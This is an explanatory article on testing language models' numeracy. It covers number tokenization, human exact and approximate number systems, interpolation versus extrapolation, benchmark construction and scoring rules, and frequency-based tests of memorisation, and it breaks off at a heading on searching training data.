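# Number tasks as tests of language models: which show generalisation and which reward memorisation

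## What is being tested when a language model is given a number task?

A language model is a program that learns from a large body of text to predict what comes next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models. Researchers often give language models number tasks, such as working out sums, comparing pairs of numbers, estimating results, and judging weights and distances. These tasks test numeracy, the ability to read, compare, estimate and calculate with numbers. Numeracy is narrower than mathematics, which also includes proving theorems and planning solutions to long problems. AI's success in mathematics has not always extended to numeracy. Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) note in *AI-rithmetic* that AI systems had won medals at international mathematics competitions while leading models still made mistakes when adding two long whole numbers.

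Much of the appeal of number tasks is that they are easy to produce and mark. But a correct answer to 24 × 18 doesn't show whether the model calculated it or reproduced "24 × 18 = 432" from its training text.

### How a number reaches the model

Before a model processes any text, a separate program called a tokenizer splits the text into tokens, the units the model reads and writes. Each token has an identification number, which the model uses to look up a vector, a list of values that training has adjusted. The identification numbers are arbitrary labels, so the one for "7" need not be larger than the one for "3". *Representing Numbers in NLP* (Thawani, Pujara and colleagues, 2021) explains that language models by default treat numbers as strings of characters, the same as words. A model can therefore learn about the size of 7 only from the contexts in which "7" appears.

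Tokenizers also differ in where they split numbers. Google's Gemma 3 gives every digit its own token, so 12345 becomes 1, 2, 3, 4, 5. Bie and colleagues found strong evidence that Google's Gemini 2.5 models do the same. OpenAI's tokenizer for GPT-4o and GPT-5 groups digits in threes from the left, which gives 123, 45. The tokenizer for Anthropic's Claude models is not public, but when Bie and colleagues queried the company's token-counting service for Claude Opus 4.1, the counts matched groups of three.

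Grouping digits in threes from the right, as people do with thousands separators, would split 12345 into 12 and 345. *How Numerical Precision Affects Arithmetical Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs* (2024) uses this scheme for its analysis. The scheme is attractive because the tokens then behave like digits in base 1,000. For example, 44505 + 9416 becomes 44, 505 plus 9, 416. Adding each column gives 505 + 416 = 921 and 44 + 9 = 53, so the answer is 53921.

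Grouping digits from the left can misalign the operands (the numbers being added) with the answer. In 8302080 + 3529456 = 11831536, it splits the operands into 830, 208, 0 and 352, 945, 6, but the answer into 118, 315, 36. The last token holds one digit in each operand and two in the answer. In *Tokenization counts*, Singh and Strouse (2024) measured how this affected the March 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They gave the models 90 additions of seven- to nine-digit numbers, each after eight solved examples, and then the same kind of problem with commas in the numbers, which force the tokenizer to group digits from the right. Accuracy rose from 75.6% to 97.8% for GPT-3.5 and from 84.4% to 98.9% for GPT-4. With GPT-3.5, other separators, such as #, worked about as well as commas, so the familiarity of commas does not alone explain the improvement.

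Those models are no longer in use, but the effect has also appeared in a later one. Bie and colleagues asked GPT-5, a 2025 model since superseded, to add random numbers of up to 100 digits and write only the answer. It was more accurate when the number of digits in each operand was a multiple of three, so that every token held three digits.

Older tokenizers handled numbers less consistently. Many used pure byte pair encoding, a method that starts from single characters and repeatedly merges the most frequent neighbouring pair into a new token until the vocabulary is full. Which numbers get their own token therefore depends on what people write about. Singh and Strouse point out that in GPT-3's vocabulary, 710 could have its own token without 711 having one. *Right to Left Integer Tokenization* (2024) adds that such vocabularies had single tokens for recent years and for common round values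 such as 10000. It argues that this pushes a model towards memorising, because the model has to learn separately how each of these tokens behaves in a sum.

Nobody has settled which scheme for tokenizing numbers is best. *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026) cites controlled experiments in favour of single digits, but Bie and colleagues found that models with single-digit tokens made more misalignment errors, in which digits end up in the wrong columns. *Are Non-BPE Tokenizers Ready to Improve LLM Numeracy?* describes the question as still lacking a systematic evaluation. When a tester gives the same sum to two models with different schemes, the models do not receive quite the same problem.

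### Seven kinds of number task

"Numeracy" covers many abilities. Thawani and colleagues sorted the tasks researchers were using into seven types, based on whether the task calls for an exact or approximate value and whether the number is "grounded" (attached to a unit or a thing) or "abstract" (bare).

| Kind | Task | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Exact, bare | Simple arithmetic | 2 + 3 = 5 |
| Exact, grounded | Arithmetic word problems | 2 balls + 3 balls = 5 balls |
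| Exact, grounded | Exact facts | Birds have two legs |
| Approximate, bare | Numeration (from numeral to value) | "19" is 19.0 |
| Approximate, bare | Magnitude comparison | 32 is larger than 23 |
| Approximate, grounded | Measurement estimation | Dogs weigh 50 lbs |
| Approximate, grounded | Numerical language modelling (filling in a number in ordinary text) | We went to the restaurant at __ p.m. |

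Comparison is grouped with the approximate tasks, even though each comparison has one right answer, because a rough idea of both sizes is usually enough to get it right unless the numbers are close. Numeration is also in this group because researchers test it by fitting a simple formula that estimates a number's value from the model's internal vector, then measuring how close the estimate is.

The table doesn't show how far memorising helps with the tasks in each cell, which varies a great deal. A model can't calculate the number of legs on a bird, so if it gets the answer right, it has remembered it, as it should. With simple arithmetic, a model can either remember the answer or calculate it.

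Ni (2026), in *Numeracy in Large Language Models*, instead divides the field into representational and procedural grounding. A model with representational grounding maps numerals to internal states that preserve their order and size, and treats 0.5, 1/2 and 50% as the same value. A model with procedural grounding carries out arithmetic correctly, including on inputs longer or larger than those in training. A model could have either without the other. Ni classes judging 9.11 to be larger than 9.9 as a representational failure. According to Hugging Face's *From Digits to Decisions*, most leading models of the time struggled with that comparison. Ni classes breakdown on long operands as a procedural failure. Both schemes borrow from psychology, and Ni treats representational grounding as the counterpart of people's sense of approximate number. The analogy is loose, because a sense of approximate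 number isn't enough to recognise that 0.5 and 50% are exactly equal.

### Exact and approximate number in people

Thawani and colleagues drew on *Core systems of number* (Feigenson, Dehaene and Spelke, 2004), a review of experiments on infants, adults and animals. The review centres on the approximate number system, which represents a quantity as a noisy magnitude, so the ability to tell two quantities apart depends on their ratio. Six-month-old infants notice a change from 8 dots to 16, or from 16 to 32, but not from 8 to 12. By ten months they can distinguish quantities in a ratio of 2:3, and adults can distinguish 7:8. Psychologists express this precision as a Weber fraction, the smallest relative difference that someone can reliably detect.

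A separate system keeps exact track of a few objects at a time. Infants who watched an experimenter hide crackers in two buckets chose the larger number when the choice was 1 against 2 or 2 against 3, but chose at random between 1 and 4. Neither system can represent 54 exactly. People learn to do that later, through symbols and teaching, and the exact rows of the table test this learned skill.

Written digits also seem to engage the approximate system. In *Time required for Judgements of Numerical Inequality*, Moyer and Landauer (1967) asked how an educated adult knows which of two digits is larger. People might judge digits as they judge lengths or weights, look up each pair in memory, or compute the answer, for instance by counting the steps between the digits. When people compared single digits, they did worse on 3 against 2 than on 2 against 8, and worse on 7 against 9 than on 2 against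 4, according to the Psychonomic Society's *More than a line*. The first of these results is the distance effect. A memorised table of pairs gives no obvious reason for it, unless people know some pairs better than others, while a noisy magnitude predicts it directly. Nearly all the answers were right, so the evidence about people's method came from which pairs they found harder.

A study of bilingual speakers provided evidence that exact calculation and estimation rely on different processes. Dehaene, Spelke and colleagues (1999), in *Sources of Mathematical Thinking*, taught people fluent in Russian and English a set of additions in one language and then tested them in both. Some problems required the exact sum and others only an estimate. MIT News' *Different kinds of math use different parts of brain, research finds* reports that people solved the exact problems faster in the language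 of training, even if it was their second language, but the language made no difference for estimates. Brain imaging was consistent with this, as exact sums engaged an area that is active when people remember verbal material, and estimates engaged a network for visual and spatial tasks.

A companion study, *Language and number* (Spelke and Tsivkin, 2001), is even more relevant to testing language models. Eight bilingual students practised, among other things, adding 54 to each of twelve numbers between 47 and 95, and picking the nearer of two values for a cube root. Half of the problems in the later test were ones they had practised, and the rest used new numbers from the same range. Practice at estimating carried over to the new numbers, but with exact sums the students did better on the ones they had practised. The sample was small, but all the students could already add two-digit numbers,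 so practice had apparently added remembered answers to a skill they already had. A score on practised problems can therefore reflect both memory and skill.

In *Exact and Approximate Arithmetic in an Amazonian Indigene Group*, Pica, Lemer and colleagues (2004) studied speakers of Mundurukú, a language of the Brazilian state of Pará that has number words only for 1 to 5. Speakers use even these loosely. When shown five dots, they said the word for five on 28% of trials. The researchers gave computer tasks to 55 Mundurukú speakers and, for comparison, 10 French speakers. When asked which of two sets of 20 to 80 dots was larger, the Mundurukú did nearly as well as the French, with a Weber fraction of 0.17 against 0.12. In another task, they watched two sets of dots disappear into a can and judged whether the total was larger than a third set. Even the lowest-scoring group answered about 81%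 of these correctly.

The results were different for exact subtraction. Participants saw up to eight dots, saw some of them removed, and had to point to the number left, which was 0, 1 or 2. The Mundurukú were almost perfect when the starting number was below 4, but got only 49.6% right when it was 8, where guessing would give 33.3%. The French speakers' accuracy hardly fell as the starting number rose. Pica and colleagues suspect that the Mundurukú lack a counting routine more than they lack number words, because they have a word for five but do not use it to mean exactly five.

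In people, then, a good sense of rough quantity does not bring exact arithmetic with it. We can't assume the same of a language model, because people have a sense of quantity before they learn symbols, while a text-trained model starts from the symbols. Only testing can show whether it also develops something like a sense of quantity, and some researchers have tested for this by measuring Weber fractions in models. The human studies do justify scoring exact and approximate tasks separately, because success at one can hide failure at the other.

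### Filling gaps and going further

In a number task, memorisation means answering from stored training examples or their close neighbours. Generalisation means answering correctly on problems that differ from the training data in a way the tester can state, such as longer operands, rarer numbers or another number base. The companies behind the leading models mostly do not disclose their training data, so testers often have to assume which problems are in-domain (inside the range of lengths, formats or values that the model trained on).

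Storing every whole sum soon becomes infeasible as the numbers get longer. There are about 8.1 × 10¹⁵ ordered pairs of eight-digit numbers, far more than any training text could hold. But a model can store parts of the calculation. There are only a million possible additions between groups of three digits (1,000 × 1,000), and a model that had learned all of them would only need to line up the groups and carry, much as children do with single-digit sums they know by heart. A general method can therefore include memorised parts, and the tester wants to know whether the method works on numbers whose full answer the model cannot have stored.

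It matters whether the test numbers lie inside or outside the range used in training. *Do NLP Models Know Numbers?* (2019) trained small models on 80% of the whole numbers from −500 to 500. Testing a model on the missing numbers in that range is interpolation, while testing it on numbers outside the range, as far out as −2,000 and 2,000, is extrapolation. The models struggled with extrapolation, both when recovering a number's value and when adding. *Analysing Mathematical Reasoning Abilities of Neural Models* (2019) introduced a set of mathematics questions with separate tests for interpolation and extrapolation, and its extrapolation tests go beyond the training data in several kinds of difficulty.

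Success at interpolation is the weaker evidence of generalisation. *Arithmetic with Language Models* (2023) points out that when a pool of sums is split at random into training and test items, nearly every test item has a close neighbour in training, so a model can succeed by filling the gaps between neighbours. To address this, the paper withheld a whole region of problems from training. Withholding problems with similar strings of digits made almost no difference, but withholding problems close to each other in value lowered accuracy by 4 to 6 percentage points. This suggests that the small model relied more on nearness in value than on similarity of digits, though it still solved most of the withheld problems.

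The formal definition of interpolation is little help with large models. A test item counts as interpolation if it falls inside the convex hull of the training data, roughly the smallest shape without dents that encloses all of it. Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021) argue in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* that this almost never happens with more than about 100 dimensions, so nearly every test is extrapolation. The number 700 lies between 500 and 900 on the number line, but a model works with vectors of far more than 100 dimensions. A tester therefore has to specify how an item goes beyond the training data, such as in length or size.

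Notation is one such respect. In *1,729 vs. १७२९*, Reddy, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) rewrote 336 arithmetic problems in 20 other digit scripts, from Devanagari to Thai. They gave them to Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 3.3 70B, none of which is a current model. The models converted numerals into the familiar digits correctly 77% to 92% of the time on average, but their accuracy dropped by about 66 to 87% when the sums used the other scripts. Adding a list that matched the digits across scripts helped more than any other change to the prompt. The values and operations had stayed the same, so what the models had learned about adding was tied in part to the way people usually write numbers.

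The boundary between interpolation and extrapolation depends on the training data. *Do NLP Models Know Numbers?* notes that researchers can turn extrapolation into interpolation by adding larger numbers to that data. A test that goes beyond one model's training range may therefore fall within its successor's.

What a number task tests also depends on what the model may do before it answers. In the direct-answer condition, it must give the result without written steps or tools. With written reasoning, also called chain of thought, it first writes out intermediate steps, which can be long. *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025) reports that GPT-5 produced an average of 21 tokens per multiplication at its lowest reasoning setting and 8,749 at its highest. With tool use, the model can hand the calculation to a calculator or a short computer program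 and copy back the result. The same sum can therefore test recall, the ability to carry out a procedure, or the ability to use a calculator, so a score means little unless the tester states which condition applied.

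## How is a number test built and scored?

The tester decides whether a model may write out its steps, and also chooses the operation, the operands, the notation, any surrounding text, the range of lengths and the rule for marking answers. A careless choice in any of these can let a model score well by recalling stored answers or by using surface cues, which are features such as length that often indicate the right answer without any calculation.

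### The operation

There are only 100 multiplications of one digit by another. A model may have memorised them all, so a perfect score on them is no evidence that it can multiply. Guessing also raises scores on questions with few possible answers. A model that guesses gets about half of two-way comparisons right, and about a tenth of questions that ask for a single digit.

Long addition has a less obvious shortcut. To write each digit of a sum, a model needs to know whether a carry is coming from the column to the right. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Number Cookbook*, point out that the two digits in that column are usually enough to tell. Digits that add up to 10 or more always produce a carry, and digits that add up to 8 or less never do. If they add up to 9, the carry depends on columns further right, but with random digits this happens in only one column out of ten. A model that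 uses only the next column to the right can therefore get most digits right. It fails on sums such as 44445 + 55556 = 100001, where a carry from the last column passes through the whole number.

*Number Cookbook* is also one of the broadest benchmarks (standard sets of questions for comparing models). Yang and colleagues took 17 tasks from the Chinese school curriculum, in four groups: arithmetic, comparison, conversion between notations, and handling digits. They combined these with four notations and dropped the combinations that made little sense or were too complex, leaving 41. In one of the digit tasks, the model adds two numbers column by column and ignores the carries, so 12345 and 34567 give 46802. A model that uses ordinary addition answers 46912, which is wrong.

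### Sampling the operands

The obvious way to pick operands, drawing them evenly from a range such as 0 to 99,999, produces mostly long numbers. *Investigating the Limitations of Transformers with Simple Arithmetic Tasks* (2021) notes that about 90% of the numbers in such a range have the maximum number of digits and 9% have one fewer. The alternative is to pick a length first and then a number of that length.

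The way a tester picks the numbers can greatly change the score. A model that adds numbers of up to four digits perfectly, but always fails when either number has five, would score 1% if the tester drew both numbers evenly from 0 to 99,999. It would score 75% if the tester first picked a length from two to five digits, with equal probability, and gave both numbers that length. Bie and colleagues avoided this problem by testing 100 sums at every length from 1 to 100 digits and reporting each length separately. Yang and colleagues also report by length, with 1,000 questions per task at each one. In their two-number questions, the shorter number has at least half as many digits as the longer one and at most the same number, so the model can't rely on the columns lining up from the left.

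Sampling by magnitude covers a wider range, from very small numbers to very large ones. *Efficient Numeracy in Language Models through Single-token Number Encodings* (Kreitner, Hager and colleagues, 2026) uses it for a suite of nine tasks. The suite accompanies BitTokens, the paper's method for feeding a number to a model as a single token. Three tasks involve comparison: finding the minimum or maximum of a list, sorting a list, and placing a number in an interval. The other six are addition (with subtraction), multiplication, division, exponentiation, the mean and the standard deviation.

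For each operand, the basic rule is to draw an exponent x uniformly between −14 and 15, then a number uniformly between 10ˣ and 10ˣ⁺¹. A value between 0.001 and 0.01 is about as likely as one between 1,000 and 10,000. *The Bicameral Model* (2026) uses a similar rule for 95% of its operands and draws the other 5% uniformly by value to keep very large numbers in the set.

Magnitude sampling creates its own shortcut, because when one operand is vastly larger than the other, their sum equals the larger operand to the precision available. Kreitner and colleagues therefore included extra pairs whose operands are similar in size. They also varied the number of significant digits, the digits left after removing leading and trailing zeros. Some easy items remain, such as 300,000 × 0.02, which needs only the times table and a count of zeros. Under their rule, both factors have a single significant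 digit in roughly 3% of multiplications.

The number of carries in each sum also needs attention. *Teaching Arithmetic to Small Transformers* (2023) warns that drawing operands evenly gives an extremely skewed set, and measures the effect on training. A small model trained on evenly drawn sums got 95.0% of additions with three carries right. Training on equal numbers of sums with zero, one, two and three carries raised this to 98.2%. To balance the lengths of the numbers, the researchers also put all 100 single-digit additions into a training set of 10,000. The model then got every single-digit addition right, but it could have done so from memory alone.

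*How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) breaks down its results by operand length and by the longest run of carries. It also includes special sets of sums, one of which has digits that suggest a long run of carries but don't produce one. A model that relies on how the digits look should make mistakes on that set.

A model can answer most number comparisons from just the leading digits. *Shattered Compositionality* (2026) observes that two numbers drawn uniformly from 1,000 to 9,999 rarely share a first digit. They do so one time in nine, so a model that compared only first digits, and guessed when they matched, would score about 94%. To correct for this, the paper divides the pairs equally into five groups according to how many leading digits they must share.

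Yang and colleagues made "hard" comparisons for the same reason. Their hard integers have equal lengths and similar beginnings, such as 12949 and 12961. Their hard fractions are all below 1, because otherwise a model could often pick the larger by checking which one exceeds 1. Yet the models did better on the hard integers than on the ordinary ones. Yang and colleagues suspect that the models made poor use of length and compared digit by digit, which is simpler when the digits line up. A cue that seems obvious to people may not help a model, so removing it won't necessarily make the task harder.

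Generating new questions for each test guards against memorised answers, provided that there are enough possible questions. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) argues that a fixed set loses its diagnostic value once leading models have mastered it, and uses a program that generates new problems with a chosen number of digits. A 15-digit multiplication such as 492950566229566 × 177454928531585 is almost certainly absent from a model's training data, but there are so few one-digit problems, such as 3 × 2, that the program cannot produce new ones.

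### Notation and wording

A tester can write the numbers as integers, decimals, fractions or in scientific notation. Yang and colleagues tested models including the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, which had to answer directly. GPT-4o added integers of up to four digits almost perfectly, but even the better models averaged below 20% accuracy on tasks with fractions and scientific notation at the same lengths. Familiarity explains only part of this gap, since adding fractions also takes more steps than adding integers.

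Comparisons between notations rarely isolate the effect of notation. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) gives models base-7 and base-10 problems with the same number of digits, and notes that the ranges differ. Three digits reach 999 in base 10 but only the equivalent of 342 in base 7. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* uses different sums for each notation, so some of the difference between its scores may be due to which sums each notation happened to get.

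The score also depends on the form of the answer. Yang and colleagues require fractions in lowest terms, so 4/5 passes but 8/10 fails. For whole-number answers, their program takes the first string of digits after the equals sign. It would read "236,654" as 236, so their instructions forbid commas. Even clear instructions may not ensure that a model interprets the task correctly. When they first showed five solved examples to Qwen2-7B, a small model from 2024, its accuracy at picking the larger of two decimals rose from 68% to 100% on the shortest numbers. The lower score had therefore partly measured whether the model could interpret the question.

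*Exposing Numeracy Gaps* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduced NumericBench, which tests how well models handle numbers in the sort of data people use. It has six datasets: arithmetic, lists of numbers, stock prices, weather records, sequences to continue, and strings of mixed letters and digits in which the model counts the separate numbers. In a typical stock question, the model has to find the date on which a share first reached a certain price. Except in the arithmetic and string-counting sets, the model picks from eight options, so random guessing would score 12.5%. In one example, the options for a total ran only from 1564 to 1577, so a rough estimate would be little help.

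In early 2025, GPT-4o found the right item 41.7% of the time in number lists but only 15.4% of the time in weather records. Three undergraduates scored 100% on both. The number lists averaged about 3,700 tokens and the weather records about 27,000, so the weather score reflects the ability to search a long text as much as numeracy. GLM-4-Long, another model of the time, scored 8.4% on the weather records. Across 1,000 questions, that is too far below the 12.5% expected from guessing to be bad luck. Trouble with the long input or the answer format is a more likely cause than poor numeracy.

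NumericBench's arithmetic set has 12,000 pairs of numbers with one to six digits before the decimal point and three after it, split equally among the four operations. The model gives its answer rounded to two decimal places. Li and colleagues found that models did about equally well on addition, subtraction and division but extremely badly on multiplication. The rounding rule may account for some of this gap. Multiplying 123,456.789 by 654,321.123 requires 13 correct digits, while the required answer for dividing the first number by the second is just 0.19.

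*Evaluating Numeracy of Language Models as a Natural Language Inference Task* (Mahendra, Spina and colleagues, 2025) tests models without written calculation. In natural language inference, a model reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or is neutral, meaning the first does not settle it. For example, if Sam had 9 dimes and his father gave him 7, it follows that he has 16, but if his father gave him "more dimes", that claim is neutral. The main set has 18,243 such pairs on arithmetic, comparison, and matching different forms of a number, such as "16" and "sixteen" or 40 mm and 4 cm.

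The researchers made most of the arithmetic pairs from existing word problems, using ChatGPT to turn each question and its answer into a statement, which they then checked. For contradictions, they swapped in a random positive number, so a model can reject a wildly wrong total with only a rough sense of size. They were stricter about sentence order, and rejected an existing set of comparisons because all its neutral pairs were made by taking a pair in which one sentence followed from the other and reversing the two. A model could learn that pattern without using the numbers. Their own neutral comparisons start from the same reversal, but they added variants with changed numbers and with "not" to disguise it.

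A further 5,000 pairs combine 500 stories with 500 equations, using each story with ten equations and each equation with ten stories. A story about adding makes a true statement when paired with an addition and a false one when paired with any other equation. A model therefore can't rely on the story or the numbers alone, except in the one-fifth of pairs that are neutral whatever the numbers.

Mahendra and colleagues tested 49 openly available models, none of them current, without solved examples or written reasoning. Gemma-2-9B-it had the best arithmetic accuracy, at 65.1%. The large models clearly beat smaller ones only at arithmetic. DeBERTa-v3, a small model trained on inference tasks, scored 45.1% on arithmetic but had the highest score of any model, 97.3%, at matching numerals to number words.

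Some of the specialised mathematics models were strongly biased towards answering that the second sentence followed from the first. InternLM2-Math-plus-7B scored 49.8% on arithmetic, where a model that always gave that answer would score 42%. Its macro F1, which weights the three labels equally, was only 0.335 out of 1. In the comparisons with phrases such as "more than", it identified no neutral pairs correctly. Its low scores may therefore reflect this bias as well as weak numeracy.

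### Inside or outside the training range

In one set of experiments, Yang and colleagues trained small models themselves on numbers of one to eight digits and tested them on longer ones as well, so they knew exactly which numbers were in-domain and which were out-of-domain. Ni also reports in-domain and out-of-domain scores on *Number Cookbook*, but for the commercial models GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, whose training data may have included numbers of some of the out-of-domain lengths.

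A paper may report results on only part of a benchmark. *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* uses the *Number Cookbook* test, but only for tasks its models had trained on and numbers of up to seven digits, in line with their training. The full benchmark goes up to 100 digits, so a reader could mistake these results for a test of generalisation. The benchmark's "S" range also varies by task, covering one to four digits for the harder tasks and one to ten for the easier ones.

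### The scoring rule

Suppose that a model works out 347 × 682 and answers 236,554. The right answer is 236,654. How wrong is it? With y for the right answer and ŷ for the model's, the common rules are:

- Exact match = 1 if ŷ and y agree in every digit, and otherwise 0
- Digit match = number of digits correct in their place ÷ number of digits compared
- Relative error = |ŷ − y| / |y|
- sMAPE = |ŷ − y| / (|y| + |ŷ| + ε)
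- log-sMAPE = min(1, log₁₀(sMAPE + ε) / −M)

Exact match scores the answer 0, and digit match scores it 5/6, or 83%. The answer is off by 100, so the relative error is 100 / 236,654, or about 0.04%. The sMAPE (symmetric mean absolute percentage error) instead divides by the sum of the correct answer and the model's answer, which gives 100 / 473,208, or about 0.00021. Testers average sMAPE over all the questions. The constant ε, 10⁻¹⁰⁰, keeps the formulas defined when the error is zero.

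Kreitner and colleagues devised log-sMAPE because ordinary sMAPE barely distinguishes a mistake in the fourth digit from one in the tenth. It measures roughly what share of M significant digits the model gets right before its first error, and they set M to 15. Here the logarithm of 0.00021 is about −3.675, and dividing by −15 gives 0.245. Unlike the two error measures, log-sMAPE rises as answers become more accurate.

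Digit match ranks other answers to the same problem differently from the three measures based on the size of the error:

| Model's answer | Exact match | Digit match | Relative error | sMAPE | log-sMAPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 236,654 (correct) | 1 | 6/6 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 236,655 | 0 | 5/6 | 0.0004% | 0.000002 | 0.378 |
| 236,554 | 0 | 5/6 | 0.04% | 0.00021 | 0.245 |
| 238,000 | 0 | 2/6 | 0.6% | 0.0028 | 0.170 |
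| 136,654 | 0 | 5/6 | 42% | 0.27 | 0.038 |

Rounding the problem to 350 × 680 gives 238,000, a sensible estimate, but digit match absurdly ranks it below 136,654. Digit match can also reward a memorised fact, since knowing that 7 × 2 = 14 is enough to work out that the product ends in 4. Relative error and log-sMAPE reward estimation instead. However, because log-sMAPE keeps M at 15 however short the answer is, missing a six-digit whole number by 1 lowers the score from 1 to 0.378.

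Yang and colleagues report digit match alongside exact match. They line up whole numbers from the right and decimal places from the left, and count missing digits as errors. A third measure, dlength, adds up the differences in length between the two numbers' whole-number parts and between their decimal parts. In their example, the right answer is 31415.92653582 and the model writes 425.925535321. The model gets 8 of 13 digits right, or 62%, although its answer is almost 99% too small. The dlength of 3 reveals the error in length. In their small models, dlength also showed that answers to sums just beyond the training range were often about a digit short.

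Researchers have argued over whether partial credit measures ability more accurately than exact match. Schaeffer and colleagues claimed that sudden leaps in the arithmetic of GPT-3 models were a product of exact match, and that progress looked smooth when scored by the number of wrong tokens. For example, a model that gets each digit right 80% of the time, independently of the others, gets a ten-digit answer fully right only 11% of the time. At 95% per digit, that rises to 60%. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey that reviews the dispute, objects that counting wrong tokens is a poor measure of arithmetic, because a model that answers 2724 to 4237 + 5487 has one token wrong but is 7,000 short. Both points hold, since exact match can exaggerate how abruptly a skill appears and partial credit can make a useless answer look nearly right.

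The same model can look innumerate or competent depending on the scoring rule. Kreitner and colleagues gave GPT-5, a 2025 model, 500 multiplications at its minimal reasoning setting and told it not to use tools. It got 14.2% exactly right. Its average log-sMAPE was 0.309, which implies that its wrong answers averaged about 0.19. That is slightly better than the rounded estimate in the table and corresponds to a typical error of about 0.25%. So GPT-5 could usually estimate the size of a product even when it couldn't calculate it exactly.

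The choice of scoring rule can also reverse a ranking. In the same tests, Gemini 2.5 Pro got 91.0% of additions exactly right with a large reasoning budget and 82.2% with a minimal one. By log-sMAPE, the minimal budget scored higher, at 0.996 against 0.974. The model made more mistakes with the minimal budget, but they were mostly in the last digits and so smaller than its mistakes with the large budget. Ni's results for two models from early 2026, both since superseded, show a similar reversal. On the longer *Number Cookbook* problems, Claude Opus 4.6 beat GPT-5.4 by exact match (50.0% against 40.2%), but GPT-5.4 did better by digit match (65.2% against 62.0%).

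The scoring rule also includes the number of attempts. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* gives models 32 attempts at each problem and reports the accuracy of the first attempt and the share of problems still unsolved after the last. A model that gets a problem right one time in ten has a 97% chance of solving it at least once in 32 attempts. The paper uses 50 problems for each combination of model, base, operation and length, so a first-attempt score of 50% has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. *Number Cookbook* has 1,000 questions for most lengths, so the same score would have a margin of about 3 points.

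## How can a tester tell a memorised sum from a calculated one?

A model can't store every sum of long numbers, so a tester can start by counting the possible sums at each length. There are 90 two-digit numbers, which make 90 × 90 = 8,100 pairs to add. Each digit added to both numbers multiplies the number of pairs by 100, which gives 810,000 pairs of three-digit numbers and about 8.1 × 10¹⁹ pairs of ten-digit numbers. A complete list of three-digit sums, written like 123+456=579, would take up about 10 megabytes, and the ten-digit list about 2.7 billion terabytes. By comparison, the Pile, a collection of English text used to train several open models in 2021, holds 0.8 terabytes.

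A model could have stored every two-digit sum, but only a negligible share of the ten-digit ones. If it reliably adds random ten-digit numbers, it can't be looking up whole answers, though it may still be combining stored parts. The numbers have to be random because a sum such as 1,000,000 + 1,000,000 may well appear in ordinary text.

For short numbers, counting the possible sums can't show whether a model memorised or calculated its answers. A model that could store all 8,100 sums of two-digit numbers may still have learned to add, just as an adult who knows 25 + 25 by heart can also add 27 + 48. Apart from looking inside the network, researchers have four main ways to find out: they compare results on common and rare numbers, search the training data for the test questions, change the rules of arithmetic, or train small models on data they fully control.

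### Comparing common and rare numbers

A model that calculates should do about as well on 23 × 18 as on 24 × 18, however often 23 and 24 appear in its training text. A model that recalls products should do better with whichever number appears more often there. Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*, using GPT-J, a now outdated model with 6 billion parameters. Its training text, the Pile, is public, so the researchers could count how often each number appeared.

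They gave GPT-J 5,000 multiplications and 5,000 additions, with a first number below 100 and a second from 1 to 50. The model had to answer directly, usually after a few solved examples. The researchers ranked the first numbers by how often they appeared in the Pile and calculated what they call the performance gap:

Δ = Acc(top 10%) − Acc(bottom 10%)

Acc is the average accuracy on questions that use those numbers. There were about 100 first numbers, so the gap compares roughly the ten most common with the ten least common. A model that got 95% of questions right with the common numbers and 20% with the rare ones would have a gap of 75 points.

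Given two solved examples, GPT-J got 35.9% of the multiplications right, and the gap was 77.6 points. Its accuracy was more than 20 points higher on questions with 24 than on those with 23. The gap rose to 89.9 points when the researchers ranked the questions by how often the first number appeared within five words of the correct answer, as 24 and 432 do in "24 × 18 = 432". For addition, accuracy was 88.2% and the gap based on the first number was 16.8 points.

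Razeghi and colleagues ran the same analysis on conversions between units of time, where they counted how often a number appeared near the name of its unit. These are GPT-J's results after 16 solved examples:

| Task | Accuracy | Performance gap (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 88.6% | 16.4 |
| Multiplication | 40.9% | 73.3 |
| Minutes to seconds | 58.4% | 82.7 |
| Hours to minutes | 42.8% | 80.1 |
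| Years to months | 56.7% | 58.7 |
| Decades to years | 100% | 0 |

Only the conversion from decades to years, which just adds a zero, reached perfect accuracy. The researchers had expected conversions to be easier than two-digit multiplication, because each kind always multiplies by the same number. Extra examples helped mostly with common numbers. Increasing the examples from two to 16 raised accuracy on minutes to seconds from 25.5% to 58.4%, but widened the gap between common and rare numbers from 62.5 to 82.7 percentage points.

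A gap of zero is hard to interpret. A model that gets everything right has no gap, even if it has memorised every answer, and there were only 100 questions about decades to memorise. A model can also have no gap because it gets almost everything wrong. Without any solved examples, GPT-J got about 1% of the hours-to-minutes questions right, and its gap was zero. Razeghi and colleagues therefore suggest that a gap of zero may be necessary to claim that a model reasons, but is probably not sufficient.

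A large gap also has more than one possible explanation, and the researchers do not claim that frequency caused the errors. Common numbers are often small or round, and 10 × 37 is easier than 83 × 37 by almost any method. The difference in accuracy between 23 and 24 is stronger evidence that frequency matters, since the two numbers are almost the same size.

Another possibility is that the model calculates, but with poorly learned numbers. Training adjusts a rare number's vector less often, so the vector may be less accurate. The model could then make mistakes with rare numbers without having stored any products. This explanation doesn't fit GPT-J very well. Razeghi and colleagues used only the 200 most common numbers, and even the rarest of these appeared millions of times. The additions used the same first numbers, but the gap there was much smaller. GPT-J could hardly have added these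 numbers so well if it couldn't tell them apart. Remembered products, or patterns close to them, better explain much of its multiplication, although the ease of small and round numbers probably accounts for some of the gap.

The test also needs public training data, which rules out most leading models. A stricter version would match common and rare numbers for size and roundness.

### Searching the training data

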